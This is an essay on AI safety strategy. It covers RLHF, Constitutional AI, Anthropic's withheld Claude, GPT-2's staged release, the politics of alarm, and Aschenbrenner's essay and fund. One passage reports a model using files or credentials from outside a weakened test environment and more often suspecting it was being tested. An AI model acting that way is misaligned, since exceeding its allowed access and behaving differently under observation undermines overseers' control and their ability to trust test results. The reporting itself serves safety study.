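In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues replaced the prompt with RLHF. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse reply. A reward model trained on only one set did far worse than chance on the other, because a helpful reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. Training on both sets largely solved this, especially in bigger models.

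The best-known result concerns the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that OpenAI had seen with InstructGPT. Anthropic's team tested models of several sizes on general knowledge, common sense and reading:

| Size of model | Effect of RLHF with no examples in the prompt | Effect with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10 billion parameters | Worse | Worse |
| 13 and 52 billion parameters | Better | About the same |

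RLHF even made large models modestly better at writing Python, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. A good prompt helped slightly more, and the workers had given their feedback on 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured larger models. But the result removed a commercial objection to alignment training. Bai and colleagues called aligned behaviour "just another capability" and concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training.

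They also found that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence (the average of the logarithm in the RLHF penalty), which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the KL divergence. Safety researchers can use this relationship to see when a model is moving so far that its reward model becomes unreliable, and product teams can use it to plan training.

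The paper is also good evidence for studying large models, because anyone who had worked only with small ones would have concluded that alignment makes models worse. But it doesn't show that researchers need the very largest models, since alignment already improved performance at 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size.

Ngo complains that "harmless" here mostly meant politically correct, which is somewhat unfair because the workers also asked for help with crimes such as robbing a bank. But offensive remarks and bank robberies don't much resemble the disasters Anthropic's founders feared, and the team worried that its methods might align models only "on the surface".

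### Constitutional AI

Collecting human judgements is slow, and the workers had taught the assistant a bad habit. They rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so it learned to say that it couldn't answer, sometimes for the rest of the conversation. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model make the judgements about harm itself, guided by a list of written principles. The method has six steps:

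1. *Answer.* An assistant trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful request. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. *Criticise.* The researchers show the assistant its answer with one of 16 principles, picked at random, and tell it to find fault. It writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. *Revise.* The assistant rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It criticises and revises each answer four times.
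4. *Imitate.* The researchers fine-tune a fresh language model on the revised answers, along with helpful answers to harmless requests.
5. *Compare.* The new model writes two replies to each harmful request. Another model judges which one better fits a principle, such as which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
6. *Reinforce.* The researchers train a reward model on these judgements, then use it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

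People still judged helpfulness, and supplied 135,296 of the comparisons used to train the reward model. A model supplied the other 182,831, about 57 per cent of the total. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

The judging model gave probabilities rather than verdicts, which let the reward model learn that some cases were close. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were near 0 or 100 per cent. The team therefore limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent, so that 99 per cent counted as 60. Without the limit, the final assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

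Workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the earlier one at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. Part of this advantage arose because the workers comparing the models had been told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasion, while the older assistant had learned from people who had no such instruction. But the model's criticisms were often inaccurate, and with too much training the assistant scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

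The method's main attraction for safety is that anyone can read its 16 principles, whereas tens of thousands of private judgements are impossible to summarise. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that a company could present such principles to Congress. The method was also an early experiment in using AI to supervise AI, which will be necessary if models' work becomes too difficult for people to judge. For a business, it removed the need for a new round of human labelling each time it wanted to change an assistant's behaviour.

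Bai and colleagues called their work "dual use", warning that it also made harmful systems easier to train and that developers might release models people had hardly observed. Ngo thinks something like this has happened inside Anthropic. He argues that the company handed more and more of the checking of AI to AI instead of finding principled ways for people to do it, and can no longer reliably tell whether its models deceive it. That last claim is his impression, and he offers no test of it. But Bai and colleagues themselves say that AI supervision works only if the supervising model keeps pace with the model it supervises and stays aligned, and a list of principles can't guarantee either.

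### The Claude that stayed in the laboratory

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 staff and had just finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Releasing it could have made Anthropic rich and famous, but Amodei decided against it.

Anthropic gave its earliest written explanation in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It had begun to offer Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Amodei's later accounts put more emphasis on the fear of a race. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had waited roughly six months because it was unsure of Claude's safety and didn't want to be the company that started a race. According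 to NDTV, he said on a podcast in February 2026 that an early release might have set off an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

The central claim is credible. The April 2022 paper, published seven months before ChatGPT's release, included conversations with a capable assistant that Anthropic wasn't selling. Even Ngo, who criticises almost everything else about the company's strategy, credits the company for this. The later emphasis on a race is compatible with the 2023 statement, in which Anthropic also said it didn't want to speed up capabilities progress.

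The delay achieved less than Amodei hoped, since ChatGPT started the race on 30 November anyway. Although Anthropic had held back Claude, its April paper explained how to train such an assistant, and the team published its data on helpfulness. One commenter on LessWrong guessed, with only about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, keeping Claude private did nothing to prevent the race and let OpenAI take the market. No public evidence confirms or rules out this guess.

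### What Anthropic wrote and what people remember

*Core views on AI safety* sorts Anthropic's research into capabilities, new alignment methods, and the study of whether alignment works. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its capabilities work. It did publish its work on RLHF and Constitutional AI, which it counted as alignment while admitting that such methods were often "economically valuable". This policy therefore let Anthropic publish the techniques that most directly turned a language model into a product.

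In the document, Anthropic promised to make "every effort" to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also warned that too much caution would leave safety researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. It promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if they met safety standards. The document contains no promise to let competitors release the best models first.

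Several people remember such a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern wrote that he discussed this with Amodei at length in October 2022, and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to raise the standard. A critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested, had the same impression.

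Some Anthropic employees have since said that this was never an explicit commitment, though it might have been what the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. Another person with close ties to the community had hardly heard of the idea before 2024, while a member of Anthropic's staff insisted that it was common knowledge in 2022. No document containing the promise has emerged. But several well-informed people came away from separate conversations with the same belief, so Amodei most likely said something close to it, perhaps meaning it as a description of current plans. Investors and recruits who cared whether it was a commitment or only a current plan had good reason to want it in writing.

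### Becoming the leader

Anthropic's restraint ended in stages. In April 2023, a month after *Core views on AI safety*, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had proposed to investors that it spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That year Claude could take in about 100,000 tokens at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. Claude 2 was still weaker than GPT-4 overall, which is consistent with the policy Gwern remembered, but also with Anthropic not yet having anything better. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. That October it became the first big laboratory to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself.

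Commercial success came later, and quickly. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) calls prophetic, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. Anthropic was then worth $183 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by the end of May 2026 it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money, above OpenAI's last valuation of $730 billion, and that on 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

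In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, though the two companies count sales through partners differently. The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Claude now does part of the research that produces its successors. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

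### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet", in a passage that the commenter kouteiheika quoted in order to mock it. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company reasons, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. (kouteiheika replied that there was nothing safe about helping the US military kill people, and that the rich and powerful would end up monopolising the technology.)

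One part of the case is that safety researchers need access to strong models. *Core views on AI safety* argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that methods such as debate and Constitutional AI work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how safety changes with scale. In recent Anthropic tests, according to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Nobody could have found or reduced that behaviour without such a model. However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, so its conduct elsewhere may be worse. The need for access also requires only that safety researchers can use a strong model, which Anthropic's could in 2022, when the company neither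 led the market nor sold anything.

The case for leading is that a company needs influence to change how its rivals behave. Amodei compared the decision about whether to release Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, in a passage reprinted in *Prisoner’s dilemma* (2024). Each company does better by releasing early, whatever its rivals do, yet all of them would be better off if everyone waited. He said he wanted to "change the ecosystem" so that companies no longer faced that choice. He called the alternative a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. A company can't start such a race if customers and governments can ignore it.

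The strongest evidence for this is the responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a developer must have in place before moving on to more dangerous models. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic was the first to publish one. It did so in September 2023, as it had promised in March. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In 2025 California passed a law, which Anthropic endorsed, requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. A think tank could have proposed the idea, and outside researchers did help develop it, but rivals probably felt more pressure once a competitor had adopted it.

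Anthropic's focus on safety has also helped it win over big businesses, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. That gives competitors a reason to copy the company. But businesses mostly pay for reliability and security, and a model can have both and still pose the long-term risks that worry Anthropic's founders.

Companies give up little by publishing a framework, and they can revise it. Critics say that Anthropic later weakened its own, for example by dropping a commitment to define the next level of safeguards before training models that reached the current one. They also point out that in 2024 it opposed parts of an earlier and stricter California bill, including enforcement before any harm had occurred. Of all its acts of restraint, Anthropic gave up the most by holding back Claude, and no other company followed its example.

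Ngo's main reply is that Amodei's push for scale at OpenAI did much to create the problem Anthropic now says it must race to solve, and Amodei rarely acknowledges this in public. That doesn't prove the present strategy wrong, because someone who helped start a race may still do more good by staying in it. If Anthropic had stopped in 2023, OpenAI and Google would have carried on.

But the history does affect how far to trust the reasoning, because Amodei made this bet before at OpenAI, where it failed because other people decided how to use the lead. The founders have far more control at Anthropic, which is an improvement. But they also have rivals close behind, investors to satisfy and $895 billion in commitments that they can hardly meet without selling ever more capable models.

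## Building stronger models to get governments' attention

Some people who built stronger models have also given a political reason for doing so. They argue that governments and the public won't act on the risks of AI until they see a capable system, so somebody should show them one. On this view, speeding AI up a little can be worthwhile if it brings sensible rules sooner.

### Who gave this reason, and when

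Ilya Sutskever has made this argument most directly. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to work out of public view until it had built a superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that he had changed his mind over the past year and now cared more about releasing AI early and in steps. He said that future systems are very hard to imagine, even for most people who work on AI, and that reading an essay about them is nothing like watching one work. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to do something about it, and AI companies would become far more paranoid about safety.

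Sam Altman made a milder argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He wrote that gradual releases give policymakers time to understand AI, experience it for themselves and regulate it. He was arguing for releasing models in steps, and took for granted that companies would build them. Altman conceded that releases might speed up an unsafe race, and promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms began to outweigh the benefits.

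The evidence on whether Dario Amodei built stronger models to get governments' attention is mainly the founders' later recollection that forecasts were meant to make people take safety seriously. The closest document from the time is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, in which Amodei, Sutskever, Jack Clark and four others asked governments to monitor AI's effects on society and measure its progress.

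Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, explained the thinking that same day in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil. Most manufacturers wouldn't open their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had more or less done that, because journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage. Four months later, Clark told the House Intelligence Committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) that OpenAI had developed GPT-2 as part of its research towards AGI, to see what abilities would emerge. So the wish to alert people explains how OpenAI announced GPT-2, but nothing from the time suggests it was why OpenAI built it.

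### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing.

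OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong decision. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss when to publish such work. OpenAI ended the section on its release strategy by inviting people excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

In May, OpenAI turned the decision into a schedule:

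| Date in 2019 | Largest model released | Share of full size | Other steps and findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | 8% | Promise to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 345 million | 23% | Larger models for selected partners; sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse |

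OpenAI's August report described a study by its partners at Cornell, in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. By November, OpenAI had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of model: 6.07 for the one released in May, 6.72 for the August one and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. The scores also imply that the model released in August already had most of the full model's ability to deceive.

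Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which isn't nearly enough. If one post in 100 were machine-written, a detector that classified both human and machine posts correctly 95 per cent of the time would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones in every 10,000. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the least that OpenAI thought a working detector would need, fewer than one in ten would be.

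Other researchers disagreed about whether the release had been worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built an open-source copy, argued that withholding GPT-2 delayed defences more than it delayed copies, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

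Etzioni's institute had helped build Grover, a similar model. In its August report, OpenAI counted Grover as a success because its developers had also chosen a staged release. In his newsletter in 2024, Clark listed Grover among the copies that OpenAI's caution had provoked. He suspected that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The warning seems to have spread both a habit of careful release and the technology itself, sometimes through the same project.

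Clark also concluded that OpenAI had foreseen the right misuses but got their timing and severity wrong. The misuses came years later, with much better models and simple interfaces, and so far had done less damage than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use had been churning out low-grade content for money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. Holding the model back could not have worked for long, because by his rough estimate the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 five years later.

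A warning that comes too early can also make later ones less credible. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI now treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake that came from expecting AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, replied that "none of it" rested on that assumption, and that OpenAI was portraying safety concerns as alarmist unless backed by overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 record supports him on the assumption, since he told 80,000 Hours on the day GPT-2 was announced that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress.

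### Congress in 2019

GPT-2 got OpenAI some attention in Washington, but not much that it didn't already have. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) had urged a House subcommittee to take AI measurement and forecasting seriously ten months before the announcement. A senator had also proposed a law against malicious deepfakes, and Clark cited the proposal on the podcast as a sign that politicians were starting to pay attention.

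Deepfakes were the subject of the June 2019 hearing too. In Schiff (2019), *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*, the committee's chairman traced his concern to the 2016 election, when he had feared that Russia would mix forged documents with the ones it had stolen. The committee was already worried, and GPT-2 gave Clark a vivid example to present. He told its members that AI usually advances faster than policy, and that governments can't respond quickly to something they don't know about. Thirteen days later he submitted a second *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), to the House science committee. Congress passed no law restricting language models.

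### From alarm to rules

ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a much larger effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months, but no major laboratory did. In May, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

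Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee that same month. OpenAI's written testimony, *Oversight of AI*, listed models the public could already use, beginning with GPT-2. But officials who notice AI don't necessarily want to restrain it. In June, the House science committee held a hearing titled "Advancing Innovation in the National Interest". Its five witnesses included a venture capitalist and the chief executive of an AI company (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

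The main results came that autumn. President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At Bletchley Park in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain set up an institute to test such models, and it still does. President Trump revoked Biden's order within 15 months. McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than the order's threshold, so it would not have covered them anyway.

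Investors moved faster than governments. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. This was four months before the Senate hearing and more than nine months before the Bletchley summit. Britain initially gave its AI taskforce, which became the testing institute, £100 million, about an eightieth of Microsoft's reported investment. By the end of October, Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion between them.

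In 2026 the American government acted more forcefully. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

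The public is also worried, as Sutskever predicted. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data cites a September poll by Quinnipiac in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Capable models do alarm people, and governments eventually act on that alarm. But it took three and a half years after ChatGPT's release to get from hearings to the June measures, and much of what the United States now has is voluntary. The rules are also hard for outsiders to judge because the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in November.

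### Whether the rules were worth the speed-up

The case for early warning depends on how long governments take to act. Suppose they need three years to turn alarm into working rules. If a striking model appears in year four and dangerous ones appear in year six, the rules arrive a year late. If somebody instead releases a striking model in year two, and the excitement brings the dangerous ones forward by six months, the rules arrive in year five, half a year before the dangerous models. Christiano's overhang argument also relied partly on people seeing early what AI can do.

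This strategy works only if officials respond to a fairly weak model. They didn't respond much to GPT-2. In 2023 they responded to models that were already good enough to sell, and those models also attracted investment. If a model has to be commercially impressive before it alarms a government, anyone who builds one to raise the alarm also speeds up the race to develop AI.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain, but Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT, which ranged from one to sixteen weeks, give a rough idea. The strongest 2026 measure kept two models off the market for 19 days, and withdrawing a model from sale does not necessarily slow work on its successor. Britain's testing institute is a more valuable result, because it has had years to learn how to examine frontier models. If it helps prevent a single disaster, that could easily justify speeding up AI by a few weeks,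 but nobody can yet show that it has.

It is also unclear who deserves credit for the alarm, because companies built the models of 2023 and 2026 largely to sell them and would have done so even if no researcher had wanted to warn a government. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, releasing ChatGPT first gave governments about three and a half months of extra notice. It also led to extra investment during those months, and a researcher who claims credit for the notice has to accept responsibility for that investment too.

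Clark himself came to doubt that alarm leads to good rules. In 2024 he opposed licences for AI developers and a worldwide pause, partly because he thought governments never give back the powers they acquire. Biden's order is a counterexample, and by then Clark had co-founded a company that licensing would affect. But he made a fair general point that people who win support for strict rules by describing one frightening future provoke opposition, and lose credibility if that future doesn't arrive on time.

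### Cheaper ways to warn people

Forecasts are the cheapest alternative to building stronger models, and Clark was offering them to Congress before GPT-2 existed. They don't seem to have achieved much alone. Clark gives one reason in his essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult": people who believe AI could end the world often don't realise how crazy they sound to policymakers. That supports Sutskever's view that people have to see the AI itself.

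A lab can show governments a stronger model without releasing it to the public. OpenAI showed Bill Gates an unreleased model in April 2019, when it was seeking investment from Microsoft, and could have given legislators a similar demonstration. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers studied versions of GPT-2 that the public couldn't get. A private demonstration still requires somebody to build the model, but it attracts fewer imitators than a public launch and doesn't create a market.

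Researchers can also support their warnings by testing existing models, without first building more dangerous ones. Clark regretted that OpenAI hadn't run an experiment for each misuse it warned about in 2019. He thought the company's comparison of real and synthetic news had helped, but it had nothing similar to support its claim about impersonation. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had tested its models with biosecurity experts, and that if progress continued, AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years.

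Clark still thinks governments should measure what AI can do, as OpenAI suggested when it announced GPT-2. In 2019 a public body with a modest budget could have done this using existing models. Its work might not have frightened anyone, but officials would have had a body to consult when ChatGPT frightened people. Sutskever's argument is also weaker now than it would have been in 2019, because most Americans already say they are worried about AI, and a more powerful model would do little to help their government decide which rules to write.

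## Leopold Aschenbrenner and the founders of Mechanize: from safety funding to racing and automation

Leopold Aschenbrenner helped give away money for AI safety, then did safety research at OpenAI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay intended to alarm the American government. *Situational Awareness* argues that AI will probably overtake people within a few years and that the United States must build such AI first. Ten months later, three researchers left Epoch AI, a forecasting institute funded largely by donors worried about AI, and founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Aschenbrenner thinks the right side must win the race because AI is extremely dangerous, while Mechanize's founders think people exaggerate the danger and want automation to come sooner.

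### Aschenbrenner before the essay

In 2020, before he had a job in AI safety, Aschenbrenner argued that faster economic growth could make humanity safer. As a student at Columbia University, he wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In his model, new technology creates dangers, but as people grow richer they spend a larger share of their income on safety, because they value staying alive more than a little extra consumption. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises, peaks and falls, and faster growth can reduce the total risk by getting humanity past the peak sooner. If the risk at the peak were 10 per cent a century, two centuries there would carry a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe, and twenty would carry 88 per cent. The argument works if more spending makes people safer, but if safety takes a fixed number of years of research, faster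 growth leaves less time for it.

In 2022 Aschenbrenner joined the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and had AI among its priorities. In September he and four colleagues published an estimate that there was a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2043. If AGI came by 2070, they thought there was a 15 per cent chance that people would lose control of it and that this would destroy humanity or its prospects. They offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed their minds. FTX collapsed in November, and the Future Fund's whole team resigned.

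In his March 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner counted about 300 full-time safety researchers. He thought alignment was solvable but that hardly anyone was seriously trying to solve it. In another essay that month, *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, he argued that even readers who cared more about money or beating China needed alignment, because nobody would be able to deploy a system they couldn't control.

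He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control systems smarter than themselves. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), lists him among its twelve authors. Nobody could yet test how well people supervise superhuman models, so the team had a small model play the part of the people:

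1. Train a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on questions with correct answers.
2. Have it answer new questions, with many mistakes.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4 on those flawed answers.
4. Compare the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

The researchers measured how much of the gap the stronger model closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the student 75 and the model trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when trained with a method that encouraged it to favour its own confident answers over its supervisor's. But students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. This is discouraging for alignment, because the reward models in RLHF do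 the same job. The technique is also commercially useful, since a laboratory that can train a good model on bad labels needs fewer good ones.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month before it disbanded the team. The Information reported that the company accused him of leaking. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company was very annoyed by a memo in which he warned the board that OpenAI's security wouldn't keep out foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason it fired him.

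### From fast progress to a government project

*Situational Awareness* joins a forecast to a political programme. The forecast takes up most of the first half:

- *Progress continues.* Companies were using about three times as much compute each year, and better methods were stretching each unit of compute about three times as far. Together that is roughly a tenfold gain a year. Aschenbrenner expected the best models of 2027 to have had effectively a thousand to a million times as much compute as GPT-4, and called AGI by then "strikingly plausible".
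- *AI takes over AI research.* A company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, who might fit ten years of progress in methods into one.
- *Superintelligence wins wars.* In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army and lost a few hundred soldiers. Superintelligence could open up a lead like that in a year or two.

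Aschenbrenner thought China could still win the AI race. It builds power stations faster than the United States, and it could steal the models or the methods behind them, because the AI labs guarded their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups. He argued that a private company can't protect itself against a major intelligence service, and that nobody would leave a company in charge of a decisive weapon. He therefore expected the American government to take over AI development in 2027 or 2028 with something like the Manhattan Project.

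The essay also makes a safety argument for having a large lead. Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable but could easily go wrong in the year when AI improved fastest. He argued that a country with a lead of a year or two could spend six months making sure its systems were safe, while a country two months ahead would have to keep going. From a strong position, the United States could also offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for an agreement not to race. Amodei had reasoned similarly about OpenAI's lead in 2019. Aschenbrenner applied the reasoning to countries and added tighter security, which the OpenAI plan had lacked.

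The forecast has proved more accurate than most from 2024. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026, which roughly matches the stage and timing he predicted. The political half of the forecast has only partly come true. The United States has withdrawn models from the market and obtained voluntary commitments, but private companies still run the laboratories.

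### Whether a lead would make anyone safer

A lead helps only if racing for it doesn't take away more time than it provides. Suppose that without a race, superintelligence would take six years and the leading country would finish 12 months ahead. A national project would cut the wait to three years and extend the lead to 18 months. The country would gain six months for safety work at the end, when researchers have the most relevant systems to study, but everyone would lose three years. The trade makes sense if most useful safety work is possible only at the end, or if China would have raced regardless, and Aschenbrenner believed both.

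Other writers doubted that China would stand by. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country that expected a rival to gain permanent military dominance would sabotage the rival's project, with cyberattacks or worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used the essay's own premises to argue against a race. If superintelligence would decide everything, they argued, racing to build it makes war more likely, and a country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Aschenbrenner could reply that these dangers also exist if the United States holds back and China doesn't. That reply needs evidence that China was already racing, and in 2024 there was little.

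In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo compared AI to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country had fairly sensible reasons to arm, such as a rising neighbour or a rival's colonies, and ended up in a war that hardly anyone wanted. Sam Marks of Anthropic replied that the comparison mostly counts against people who are trying to help one competitor win. He did not count himself among them, but the criticism fits *Situational Awareness*, which has a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". Another commenter thought the Second World War was a better parallel, arguing that no plan will work if it depends on the least careful developer choosing to cooperate.

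Ngo also compared arguments for doing a little more of something dangerous now and less later to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The investor has to guess what other investors will do, and they are guessing too. A government that races towards superintelligence and plans to slow down for the last six months has the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner has since tried to time the stock market in this way.

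### The fund

Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, in mid-2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that it had about $225 million in early backing from investors including Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund mostly avoided AI developers' shares and invested in companies that supplied what those developers needed, such as data centres, memory chips and electricity. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reports that it also invested in Bitcoin miners, whose sites already have the power supply that AI needs.

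| Date | Reported size | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion | Money under management | Fortune |
| End of March 2026 | $13.68 billion | Listed shares and options | Regulatory filing |
| Early July 2026 | $45 billion, or more than $20 billion | Assets at the peak | CNBC; Financial Times |
| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion | What remained after a forced sale | CNBC |
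| November 2026 | More than $10 billion | Mostly private investments | Financial Times |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), $8.46 billion of the March total was in put options on chip makers, which gain value when the companies' share prices fall. Filings count such options at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually many times what the buyer paid. The two peak figures may differ because the larger one includes assets the fund bought with borrowed money.

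Stanciuc reports that the fund had borrowed enough to hold roughly four dollars in investments for every dollar of its own. At that ratio, investors lose 40 per cent of their money if prices fall 10 per cent, and all of it if prices fall 25 per cent. When AI shares dropped sharply in July 2026, the banks demanded more collateral. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that Aschenbrenner had to sell Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment company, all the shares he had bought with loans, at a discount.

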